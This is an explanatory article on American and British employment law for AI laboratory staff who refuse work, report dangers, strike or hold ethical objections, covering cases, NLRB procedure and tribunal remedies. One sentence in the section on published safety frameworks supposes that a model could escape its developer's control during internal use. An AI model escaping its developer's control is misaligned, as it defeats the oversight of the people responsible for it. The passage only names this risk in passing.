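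A Labor Department rule covered this situation. An employee may refuse work if she has no reasonable alternative, a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury, and there is too little time for an inspection. Where possible, she must first have asked the employer to fix the problem. Whirlpool argued that the department had no power to make the rule, because Congress had rejected proposals to let workers walk out on full pay. The Court unanimously upheld the rule, noting that it did not require employers to pay workers who refused or let workers shut down a plant.

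Deemer and Cornwell refused together, and the rule protected both. But the rule covers an employee who declines "to expose himself to the dangerous condition", so it does not help a researcher who is safe at her desk and worried about harm to strangers. It could protect staff who refuse to check a model's advice by culturing a pathogen with broken containment equipment. If the laboratory punished them, they would have only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department.

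### The doctor who refused to work with saccharin

In 1975 Grace Pierce, a physician and research director at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey, was working on a liquid form of the diarrhoea drug loperamide for infants, children and the elderly. The formula contained about 44 times as much saccharin as federal rules allowed in a can of diet drink, and scientists were debating whether saccharin caused cancer. Her project team agreed that the formula was unsuitable and that an alternative would take about three months to develop. Management wanted to proceed, and the rest of the team gave way. Pierce, its only physician, refused to continue because she believed that giving the drug to patients would violate the Hippocratic oath. The company took her off the project, and she resigned over what she regarded as a demotion.

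In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation*, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against Pierce in 1980, reversing an appeals court that had ordered a trial. It assumed for the appeal that the company had in effect dismissed her. The court also gave other employees a new right to sue over a dismissal that violated "a clear mandate of public policy". The mandate could come from legislation, regulations or court decisions, and sometimes from a professional code of ethics.

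The court found that Pierce's objection rested on her personal morals rather than a recognised professional code. She did not argue that the research was illegal or amounted to malpractice. The oath was too general to forbid it, and scientists disputed the risk from saccharin. Ortho could not test the drug on people without the consent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so continuing the research put no patient in immediate danger. The judges feared "chaos" if a single doctor could decide by her own conscience whether a project should continue. One judge dissented and would have given more weight to medical ethics.

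The fear of chaos is the weakest part of this reasoning, because Pierce's refusal did not stop the project. The company could assign another doctor, and the dispute was about what happened to her afterwards. A moral refusal clause that lets the company replace the person who refuses avoids the problem that worried the court. The FDA argument is stronger, because a researcher who objects early, while an independent regulator still has to approve the product, has less reason to say that her refusal was the only safeguard.

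### Would a published safety framework change the result?

An AI company in the United States generally needs no regulator's approval to release a model, so its lawyers could not repeat Ortho's best argument. The company may be the only one to check a model before millions of people use it, and some risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, can arise during internal use.

A laboratory's own safety framework would not have satisfied the *Pierce* test when it was purely voluntary, because a company's promise is not public policy. SB 53 changes this for the largest developers by requiring them to publish a framework and comply with it, and a breach can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A promise in such a developer's framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before release is therefore backed by a statute.

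Suppose a manager in California orders an engineer to release a model without that test, and she refuses. The release would violate SB 53, so section 1102.5(c) should protect her, although SB 53 has no provision on refusal. If the company dismissed her, she could also sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the California Supreme Court accepted such a claim from an inspector who had objected to his company shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The court relied on federal safety regulations as the source of public policy.

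The protection would depend on the framework's exact words. A promise to "consider" further testing would give her little to rely on. The company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the model had passed every promised test but she thought the tests were too easy, she would be in almost the same position as Pierce, with a professional judgement that her employer was entitled to reject. The Hippocratic oath did not help Pierce, who was a doctor, so general codes such as that of the Association for Computing Machinery, which tells computing professionals to avoid harm, are unlikely to help her.

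New Jersey has since made refusal easier to defend through its Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986, which covers employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, an activity they reasonably believe is unlawful or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health or safety. JD Supra, a legal publisher, notes that New York's amended law closely mirrors its wording. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil* (1998), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for a toxicologist whom Mobil dismissed after he told managers of a Japanese subsidiary to stop selling petrol with dangerous levels of benzene. The court did so even though the people at risk were in Japan. Pierce would have a better chance under this Act, but she would still have to identify a clear public policy against her company's research.

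### Religious and moral objections in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work, gives some employees a more direct way to refuse. Employers with at least 15 staff must accommodate religious practice unless this would impose a substantial burden on the business, a standard the Supreme Court made harder for employers to meet in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Federal guidelines count moral beliefs as religious if a person holds them as strongly as others hold traditional religious views. A Quaker engineer or a committed secular pacifist could ask Google to assign someone else to its targeting software. Google has thousands of engineers, so it would struggle to show a substantial burden if only a few people asked.

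The objector does not have to refuse everything connected with war. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), a Jehovah's Witness was willing to make sheet steel but resigned when his employer moved him to tank turrets. The Supreme Court held that Indiana could not deny him unemployment benefits, and that courts should not judge whether his moral line was reasonable. The case concerned a state benefit, but the same approach would help a researcher who trains Gemini for general use and declines to adapt it for weapons.

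American courts usually treat objections to one government's policies as political, and Title VII does not protect political opinions. The staff Google dismissed after the 2024 sit-ins have therefore relied on the statute's ban on retaliation against people who oppose discrimination. They say they were partly protesting Google's treatment of its Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees. In September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to dismiss that claim at an early stage, HR Dive reported, though she dismissed some claims under state law. Google had argued that the protest was too disruptive to qualify for protection, and the judge wanted more facts before deciding. The plaintiffs are suing together, but the ban on retaliation protects their complaint about discrimination at work, not their objection to the contract with Israel.

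### Whistleblowing in Britain

The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information about wrongdoing or danger. Under section 43B, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show something on a list that includes a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, danger to the health or safety of "any individual", and a cover-up. According to Acas, sexual harassment has been on the list since April 2026.

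British protection is wider than SB 53's in most respects. It covers every worker at a laboratory, has no threshold of 50 victims, and applies to danger anywhere in the world and to breaches of foreign law. It would therefore protect a DeepMind researcher in London who told her manager that Google had broken its published framework, because she could cite SB 53 as the legal obligation.

The disclosure must contain information, not just an opinion. "Gemini is unsafe" would probably fail this test, while "Gemini gave working instructions for a nerve agent in 12 of 50 tests, and we release it on Friday" would almost certainly pass. The worker can make the disclosure to her employer, a legal adviser, or a regulator on a statutory list if the matter falls within its remit. The AI Security Institute does not appear to be on that list. Telling a journalist is protected only under stricter conditions.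 She must usually have raised the matter with her employer first, or reasonably fear punishment or a cover-up if she does, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. She has no protection if the disclosure is itself a crime, which could exclude leaks of classified contract terms under the Official Secrets Act.

A joint letter can protect everyone who signs it. The Act treats telling someone what they already know as bringing it to their attention, so a later signature counts as much as the first. But a letter that goes only to teammates may not count as a disclosure to the employer. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Liguori wrote to her immediate colleagues at DeepMind, urging them to act over Project Nimbus, and then shared news articles in internal channels. Someone in her position would be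 safer sending the facts to a manager as well.

Section 47B forbids detriments for whistleblowing, and section 103A makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee mainly for whistleblowing, from the first day in the job. The test for detriments is easier for the worker to meet than the test for dismissal. In *Fecitt* (2011), a case about staff at an NHS walk-in centre, the Court of Appeal held that a detriment is unlawful if the disclosure materially influenced it. This is close to the test that Katsaroumpas wants for strikers. If a promotion panel marked a researcher down a little for striking and a little for reporting a dangerous test result, her claim over the report would be much stronger than her claim over the strike.

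None of this protects a researcher who refuses to do the work. If she reports that a targeting project endangers civilians and then declines to work on it, Google can dismiss her for declining, as long as that is its real reason. Tribunals also separate a disclosure from what the worker did to gather evidence for it. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to prove that it was insecure. The Court of Appeal held that the school had punished him for the break-in, not for reporting the weakness. An engineer who runs unauthorised tests on a model to expose a flaw could lose for the same reason.

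Breese reports that in early November 2026 a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce DeepMind's non-disparagement clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Section 43J already voids any contract term that tries to prevent a protected disclosure, so the promise mainly helps people whose criticism reveals no wrongdoing, such as those with a moral objection to a lawful contract.

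### Serious and imminent danger in Britain

Sections 44 and 100 of the Employment Rights Act protect some refusals. Section 44 protects workers from detriment, and section 100 protects employees from dismissal, with no minimum length of service. They apply if someone reasonably believes there is serious and imminent danger and either leaves a dangerous workplace or takes "appropriate steps" to protect themselves "or other persons".

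In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat, and left his job. An employment tribunal rejected his claim because it thought "other persons" meant only fellow workers. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed and held that the phrase included customers. Unlike the American rule in *Whirlpool*, British law therefore protects some people who refuse work to protect the public.

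For AI staff, the hardest condition to meet is that the danger must be imminent. Suppose the engineer who maintains a hospital's emergency model learns that an update due that evening makes it miss strokes. If she refuses to install it and tells her manager why, she is in much the same position as the chef. An engineer who refuses to adapt Gemini for a military customer that may use it against unknown people next year is not in that position. A researcher may sincerely believe that superintelligence could kill everyone within a decade, and many experts share her concern, but a tribunal would be unlikely to call the danger imminent during an ordinary training run.

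Her steps must also be appropriate given what she knew and what help was available. For example, calling the hospital might be appropriate when deleting the model would not. The employer has a defence to an unfair dismissal claim if her action was so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed her for it.

Nothing in the sections stops several people from using them together, and section 237 of TULRCA lets them claim unfair dismissal on these grounds even if their action counts as unofficial. If the hospital's four on-call engineers all refused to install the update, each could claim. But they could not use the sections for a general protest. In *Balfour Kilpatrick v Acheson* (2003), workers for an electrical contractor walked out over wet conditions on a building site. Telling the employer about a hazard by "reasonable means" is a separate ground in section 100, and the Employment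 Appeal Tribunal held that a walkout did not qualify. A group relying on these sections should report the danger first, refuse only the dangerous task, and return to normal work once the danger has passed. If the engineers stayed out until the company promised an ethics body, they would be taking industrial action without a ballot.

### Ethical beliefs in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination over philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. The leading case is *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, said it had selected him for redundancy because he believed that climate change was catastrophic and that people had a moral duty to prevent it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that such a belief could qualify, and the parties settled before a tribunal decided why he had lost his job. Under the *Grainger* test, a belief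 must:

- be genuine;
- be a belief, and not an opinion based on the present state of information;
- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life;
- have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and the rights of others.

Pacifism would easily qualify as a protected belief. A belief that advanced AI threatens humanity, and that people have a duty to prevent this, closely resembles Nicholson's. The employer's best objection would be that the researcher's view is only a forecast, which she would revise if the next experiments came out differently, so she would do better to state her moral principle than her estimate of the probability of disaster.

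A protected belief does not give a researcher a right to act on it at work. In *Ladele* (2009), a registrar in Islington refused to conduct civil partnerships because of her Christian beliefs. Colleagues could have covered for her, but the Court of Appeal held that the council could require her to conduct the ceremonies because it was entitled to insist that all its registrars treat gay people equally. The European Court of Human Rights upheld that result in 2013. A researcher who declined to build weapons would not be denying anyone equal treatment, so Google would need a different justification for requiring her to do the work.

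Her best argument would be indirect discrimination. If Google ordered everyone on a team to take military work, the rule would put pacifists at a disadvantage, and Google would have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. That would be hard if a willing colleague was available. The claim is also stronger when people share the belief. An employee of the fashion company Mulberry who refused to sign a copyright agreement because she believed in creators' rights lost an indirect discrimination claim in 2018, partly because nobody else was known to hold that belief. Twenty DeepMind researchers who could show that they shared a principled objection to autonomous weapons would not have that problem.

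The law protects speaking about a belief more strongly than refusing work over it. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that a school had unlawfully dismissed a member of staff over Facebook posts about sex education, because dismissal was disproportionate even if some of her language was objectionable. Leigh Day's *Tribunal finds council sacked woman over her beliefs* (2026) reports that Manchester City Council lost a 2026 case after dismissing an equality specialist whose colleagues had objected to her beliefs.

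### The dismissed DeepMind engineer

One AI engineer has brought a claim that combines several of these rights. He worked at DeepMind in London, where he used internal forums, email and flyers to criticise Google's supply of technology to the Israeli military. He also helped organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, to restore Google's commitment on weapons and surveillance. Foxglove, the campaign group supporting him, says in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) that human resources staff gave him the strong impression that they wanted him to stop. Google dismissed him in autumn 2025 after he distributed more flyers and posters.

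He is claiming unfair dismissal, whistleblowing detriment and discrimination over his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. In Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*, a Google spokesperson said that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with its policies. There seem to be no reports of a hearing or result as of early December 2026.

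He argues that he was whistleblowing because he was drawing attention to Google's failure to meet a legal obligation to prevent genocide. Google can reply that the Genocide Convention puts that duty on states. This might not defeat his claim, because a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief and can be wrong about the law. His case would be easier if he had also told managers that people in Gaza were in physical danger, since section 43B covers danger to any individual, even without a breach of the law. Google could also argue that flyers addressed to colleagues were not disclosures to the company, which would make his emails and meetings with human resources more important.

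The belief claim may be the stronger one. A tribunal would probably accept that opposition to complicity in war crimes passes the *Grainger* test, and Google would then have to explain why it dismissed him for how he expressed it. In the closest precedent, an animal welfare charity dismissed Jordi Casamitjana after he told colleagues that its pension fund invested in companies that tested on animals. In January 2020 a tribunal ruled that his ethical veganism was a protected belief. The charity settled two months later and accepted that he had done nothing wrong.

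## What happens when a laboratory breaks these laws?

If a laboratory dismisses an American researcher in breach of the NLRA, she needs a government lawyer to take up her case, and she can usually win no more than her job back and the money she lost. A British researcher brings her own claim to an employment tribunal. Tribunals rarely give anyone their job back, but from 1 January 2027 there will be no cap on what they can award for unfair dismissal. Either case can take years, whereas a British employer can ask a court to stop a strike within days.

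Suppose that on 11 January 2027 a laboratory dismisses two researchers, neither of whom supervises anyone. One, in California, had organised a letter from 40 colleagues asking for a moral refusal clause. The other, in London, had joined a research strike that the CWU had called, after a valid ballot, to seek the same clause. Each has a salary of 200,000 a year in her local currency, and shares worth another 300,000 were due to vest each year until January 2030.

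### Filing a charge with the NLRB

The Californian has until July to file a charge, the form that opens a case, at one of the NLRB's regional offices. Filing is free, and she doesn't need a lawyer. The six-month limit is strict. According to an NLRB summary (2026), the Board let a postal worker file late against her union in April 2026, but only because its representative had repeatedly misled her, and one of the three members dissented.

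She should gather her evidence before she files. In December 2025 the agency changed its procedure to cope with a backlog, and it can now dismiss a charge without investigating if the person who filed it doesn't send initial evidence (Moore and Thomas, 2026, *The NLRB's Backlog Leads to Change in Unfair Labor Practice Charge Process*). She has two weeks to send it, and Proskauer's *Beating the Backlog* (2026) lists a timeline of events among the requirements. The letter, her performance reviews and the names of witnesses would help. Downloading internal files that she had no reason to see would hurt her case, because the laboratory could cite it as the real reason for her dismissal, as Google did in 2019.

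The charge then waits for an investigator. In early 2026 the regional offices had more than 17,000 open investigations, 10,000 of them over six months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Has 17,000 Open Unfair Labor Cases, Operations Chief Says*. In August the general counsel, Crystal Carey, reported that she had cut the number of open cases by more than half (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Watch This Space*, 2026).

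The Californian's wait should therefore be shorter than it would have been a year earlier. But the agency has also become more likely to dismiss charges, according to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Between January 2025 and April 2026 it dismissed 34.7% of the charges that unions filed against employers, 14.2 percentage points more than in 2024. The rate for charges from individual workers rose by 10.7 points. The think tank blames the new procedure and a staff shortage, since more than 150 people left the agency in 2025 and it hired only eight. Its figures don't show how many of the extra dismissals involved weak charges.

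### The general counsel's decision

If the regional office finds no merit in the charge, the researcher can appeal to the general counsel's office in Washington within two weeks. She can't appeal further, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that courts may not review the general counsel's decision not to prosecute. The president appoints the general counsel. A general counsel who thinks letters about military work fall outside the NLRA can therefore end such cases before any judge considers them.

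Carey's August memorandum doesn't require regional offices to send any type of case to headquarters for advice, according to the NLRB. But it identifies the precedents she opposes, and Davis Wright Tremaine expect her to drop, or even concede, some arguments that rely on them. So the Board's current case law may help the Californian less than it appears to, even before the Board changes it.

If the office finds merit, it first tries to settle. It can accept an agreement with the laboratory even if the researcher rejects it. NLRB guidance from 2025 covers clauses in which the employer admits no wrongdoing. A settlement would probably bring the researcher money years earlier than a judgment, but her colleagues would still not know whether the law protects their letter.

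The agency can also ask a federal court to return her to work while the case continues, which could help her more than any later award. These orders, known as 10(j) injunctions, have become harder to get. In 2024 the Supreme Court sided with Starbucks, which had dismissed seven workers during a union drive in Memphis, and held that the agency must pass the same demanding test as anyone else seeking an injunction. Carey has since told her staff that requests should be rare, according to JD Supra's *A More Measured NLRB*.

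### From the judge to the appeals court

If the parties don't settle, the general counsel issues a complaint, and a government lawyer argues the case before one of the agency's judges. The losing side can then appeal to the Board. The appeals that the Board decided in one week of April 2026 had taken between 21 and 38 months from the judge's ruling, partly because the Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025.

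A company that loses before the Board can go to a federal appeals court or wait for the Board to seek enforcement there. Ronald Vincer, the plastics worker who objected to his employer's Covid-19 precautions, lost his job in March 2020. His case was still going in 2025, when an appeals court sent it back to the Board.

Four of the Board's five seats are filled. The chairman, James Murphy, and two other members, Scott Mayer and James Macy, are Republicans, and David Prouty is a Democrat, according to Foley & Lardner's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026). Murphy's term ends in December 2027, Mayer's in December 2029 and Macy's in August 2030. If the Californian's case reached the Board in 2030, a president who took office in January 2029 might already have replaced most of them.

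### What the Board can order

The Board can order the laboratory to offer the researcher her old job back and pay her what she would have earned, with interest, minus what she earned elsewhere. It also makes the laboratory tell its staff that it broke the law. The Board can't impose fines, award punitive damages, or compensate her for distress.

In *Thryv* (2022) the Board decided that employers should compensate workers for all "direct or foreseeable" financial harm, such as medical bills they incurred after losing their health insurance. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who is fired generally has 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. If she has to leave, she could argue that the laboratory should pay for her move.

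Appeals courts disagree about *Thryv*. The Sixth Circuit rejected it in 2025, reasoning that the NLRA provides only for reinstatement and back pay (Labor Relations Update's *Rejected Again* (2025)). The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, enforced an order against the department store Macy's that relied on *Thryv*, but it agreed that the Board may not award "consequential damages" (*Int'l Union of Operating Engineers v. NLRB* (2025)). The Supreme Court declined to hear Macy's appeal in June 2026, according to HR Law Watch. Since Carey wants the Board to reconsider *Thryv*, the Californian shouldn't count on more than her lost earnings.

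### The Board's independence

The NLRA lets the president remove a Board member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democrat, in January 2025 without relying on either ground. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not give members of the Federal Trade Commission this kind of protection. Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* concludes that Board members will probably lose their protection too, although Wilcox could argue that the Board works more like a court.

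If it falls, a new president could replace the whole Board at once instead of waiting for members' terms to end. The outcome of a researcher's case would then depend even more on who was president when the Board decided it.

Employers have made related arguments to stop cases against them. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld orders halting NLRB proceedings against SpaceX and two other employers. It held that the rules protecting the Board's members and judges from removal were probably unconstitutional (Hiller, *Fifth Circuit Upholds Injunction Because NLRB Structure Is Likely Unconstitutional*). In April 2026 the Supreme Court refused to consider a union's challenge to that ruling (Campbell, 2026, *Justices Won't Consider Union's Right To Seek SpaceX Appeal*).

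*Slaughter* may make this tactic less effective. The employers object that the officials who could dismiss the NLRB's judges are also hard to dismiss, which puts two layers of protection between the judges and the president. If those officials lose their protection, only one layer remains, and courts have long accepted that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Law Gap Remains in Fifth Circuit Until High Court Rules*. A laboratory based in California would also struggle to bring such a case in Texas unless it dismissed the researcher there.

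In 2022 SpaceX dismissed a group of engineers over an open letter that criticised its chief executive, Elon Musk, and the NLRB issued a complaint in 2024. The National Mediation Board, a separate federal agency, later decided that SpaceX comes under the Railway Labor Act, which covers railways and airlines. The NLRB therefore dismissed the charges, as Mealey's *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026) reports. Four years after the letter, the engineers had no NLRB ruling on whether the NLRA protected it. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and could try the same argument against xAI's researchers, but it would have to connect their work with transport.

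### Why states can't step in

In 2025 California and New York each passed a law that would have let a state agency hear private-sector labour cases when the NLRB was failing to act. Federal courts have blocked most of California's law and all of New York's.

California's AB 288 would have sent cases to the state's Public Employment Relations Board if the NLRB lacked a quorum, lost its independence or took too long. A federal judge suspended those provisions in December 2025, according to CalChamber's *US Court Largely Suspends California's New Labor Law* (2026), but left some other parts in place, according to MacDonald and Rosenquist's *Federal Court (Mostly) Blocks California's Push into Labor Law*. The order was preliminary, so it did not finally decide the case. On 20 July 2026, a court permanently barred New York from enforcing its own law, according to Eron and Gruttadaurio's *Federal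 Court Permanently Enjoins New York State's Effort to Replace the NLRB* (2026).

Both courts relied on *Garmon* (1959), a Supreme Court case about union picketing in San Diego. *Garmon* bars states from regulating conduct that the NLRA even arguably protects or prohibits, because Congress wanted one agency to develop one national policy. The NLRB had declined to hear the dispute because the businesses were too small to meet its standards, but the Supreme Court still held that California's courts could not award damages against the union. Congress then let states handle disputes that the Board declines as too small, but that exception wouldn't help staff at a large laboratory.

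The state laws therefore faced a precedent in which the federal agency's refusal to act had made no difference. If the Board lost its quorum again, the Californian would have to wait until the Board had enough members.

Federal labour law generally does not displace state laws that serve a different purpose. California's SB 53 and its general whistleblower law protect the public from dangerous models and unlawful conduct, so a researcher whose employer punishes her for reporting either can sue in a state court. If her employer dismissed her for organising colleagues, she would have more trouble suing for wrongful discharge under state law. The laboratory would argue that her complaint belongs before the NLRB, and it would probably win.

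### A tribunal claim in London

The Londoner also has about six months to act, because Parliament doubled the time limit for tribunal claims on 1 October 2026. She must first notify Acas, which offers conciliation for up to 12 weeks while the time limit is paused. If that fails, she can file a claim without paying a fee. No official can block her case as the American general counsel can, but nobody prosecutes it for her either, so she must get a lawyer through her union, pay for one, or argue the case herself. Each side normally pays its own costs, whoever wins.

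In the UK, a researcher's dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason was that she took part in protected industrial action, so the tribunal won't consider whether the laboratory behaved reasonably. The laboratory could still argue that the action wasn't protected, or that it dismissed her for another reason.

A multi-day hearing in London can easily be more than a year away. The DeepMind engineer Google dismissed in autumn 2025 was apparently still waiting in December 2026. After the ruling, either side can appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, but only on a point of law.

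An employment tribunal can order the laboratory to take back a dismissed researcher, but if she was a protected striker, it must wait until the industrial action is over. Such orders are very rare. A laboratory that refuses to comply must pay an additional award of up to a year's wages, with weekly pay capped at about £750, so refusing would cost Google up to about £39,000 on top of her compensation.

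### Keeping her pay until the hearing

Some dismissed employees can ask for interim relief, the nearest British equivalent of a 10(j) injunction. If a tribunal thinks the claim is likely to succeed, it can order the employer to keep paying the employee until the final hearing. She doesn't have to return the money if she later loses. For someone on £200,000 who waits 18 months, this would be worth £300,000 in salary alone.

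A London researcher dismissed for striking can't apply for interim relief. Section 161 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 limits it to dismissals for union membership, union activities and closely related reasons, and the courts don't treat taking industrial action as a union activity. Researchers dismissed for whistleblowing can apply under the Employment Rights Act 1996.

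An organiser may be better protected than the strikers. In *Britool v Roberts* (1993) the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that planning a strike could be a union activity. If Google dismissed a CWU representative in the week before a strike for organising it, she could seek interim relief, but colleagues dismissed the following week for taking part could not. She would have to apply within seven days of losing her job, with a signed certificate from a union official, so the CWU should have the paperwork ready before any strike.

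### Punishment short of dismissal

Suppose the laboratory had kept the Londoner but refused her next grant of shares, worth £300,000, mainly to punish her for the strike. She could claim for a detriment under section 236A of TULRCA. Compensation for detriments has no limit and can include an award for injury to feelings, according to A&O Shearman's *UK industrial action reform*. These awards usually run from about £1,000 to £60,000, and aren't available for unfair dismissal, which compensates only financial loss.

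The tribunal can also raise or lower an award by up to 25% if one side unreasonably ignored the Acas code on disciplinary and grievance procedures. If she claimed only for the loss of her shares, she could receive £375,000 if the laboratory had refused to hear her grievance, or £225,000 if she had not raised one. She should therefore complain in writing before going to a tribunal.

On the UK Labour Law Blog, Katsaroumpas criticises the new right because only individuals can enforce it. Someone who still works for the laboratory may be afraid to sue it, and the CWU can't bring the claim in its own name. He points out that some other European countries let unions sue, or let courts cancel the punishment. A British tribunal could compensate the Londoner for a lost promotion but couldn't order the laboratory to promote her.

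### Stopping a strike before it starts

A British laboratory's strongest legal option against a strike is an injunction, a court order that would require the CWU to call it off. Google would learn the strike date at least ten days in advance and could apply to the High Court at once. The judge would consider lawyers' arguments and documents, usually without questioning witnesses, and could rule before the strike began.

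Google would need to show a serious issue for a full trial to decide, such as whether the dispute was really about military contracts, but would not have to prove that the strike was unlawful. The judge would then consider which side would suffer more from a wrong decision at this stage. Section 221 of TULRCA also requires the judge to consider how likely the union is to prove at trial that there was a trade dispute.

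The CWU would argue that a delay could make the strike ineffective, especially if a model were about to be released. Google would argue that damages couldn't cover its losses, because the law caps them at £1 million against the largest unions. The first hearing usually settles the matter, since few unions will wait many months for a trial.

In 2019, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Royal Mail voted by 97% to strike. The High Court blocked the strike because the union had encouraged members to collect their voting papers at work and vote there, when the law required a postal ballot free from interference. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. Courts have been more forgiving of small clerical errors since a 2011 case involving the rail union RMT, but a union that loses in court must usually ballot again before it can strike.

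If the CWU disobeyed an injunction, a court could impose an unlimited fine and seize the union's assets. Anyone who stayed on strike after the union withdrew its call would be taking unofficial action.

The Norris-LaGuardia Act rarely leaves American laboratories this option, but they can dismiss people for a research strike instead.

### What the two researchers could recover

Suppose each researcher is out of work for six months and then finds a job with the same salary but only 100,000 a year in shares. Over three years she would have received 1.5 million at the laboratory, but she actually receives 750,000, a loss of 750,000. The table compares this with her loss if she found an equally well-paid job after two months. It leaves out tax, interest and the small basic award that British tribunals add for length of service.

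| | Slow return to work, at lower pay | Equal job after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over three years | 750,000 | about 83,000 |
| Most the NLRB would award | $750,000 | about $83,000 |
| Most a tribunal would award for a dismissal in December 2026 | about £123,500 | about £83,000 |
| Most a tribunal would award for a dismissal from 1 January 2027 | £750,000 | about £83,000 |

The third row shows the effect of the present British limit, which is the lower of a year's pay and about £123,500. If this limit still applies to dismissals before 1 January, as seems likely, being dismissed a few weeks before that date would cost the Londoner more than £600,000. The limit does not apply to whistleblowing or discrimination claims, so highly paid employees have had a strong reason to describe their dismissals as one or the other.

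Most of the loss in this example is in shares, and the laboratory would dispute that part of the claim. In Britain, share plans often say that employees who lose their jobs can't claim for unvested shares. Such clauses have defeated claims for breach of contract, but they probably can't reduce an award for unfair dismissal, because the Employment Rights Act voids terms that limit its protection. In the United States, back pay should include shares that would have vested before the Board's decision. If the shares are not publicly traded, or their price has changed sharply, both sides will need experts to value them.

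Both countries require a dismissed employee to look for other work, and both deduct her new earnings from her compensation. The easier it is for AI researchers to find new jobs, the less a laboratory pays for dismissing them unlawfully. Even the full $750,000 is about one minute of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. British tribunals can add a penalty of up to £20,000, payable to the government, if the employer's conduct was particularly bad, but they seldom do. A large laboratory has more to fear from bad publicity and from other employees resigning in protest.

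The Californian might recover more from a whistleblowing claim than from the NLRB. She could file it in a state court without waiting for a government lawyer, and a jury could compensate her for distress and, in serious cases, award punitive damages. A private arbitration agreement with her employer could deny her a jury, although Google stopped requiring its employees to accept such agreements in 2019. She would also have to show that she reported a danger or a breach of the law that the state statutes cover. Her letter would not qualify, because it asked only for a right to refuse military projects.
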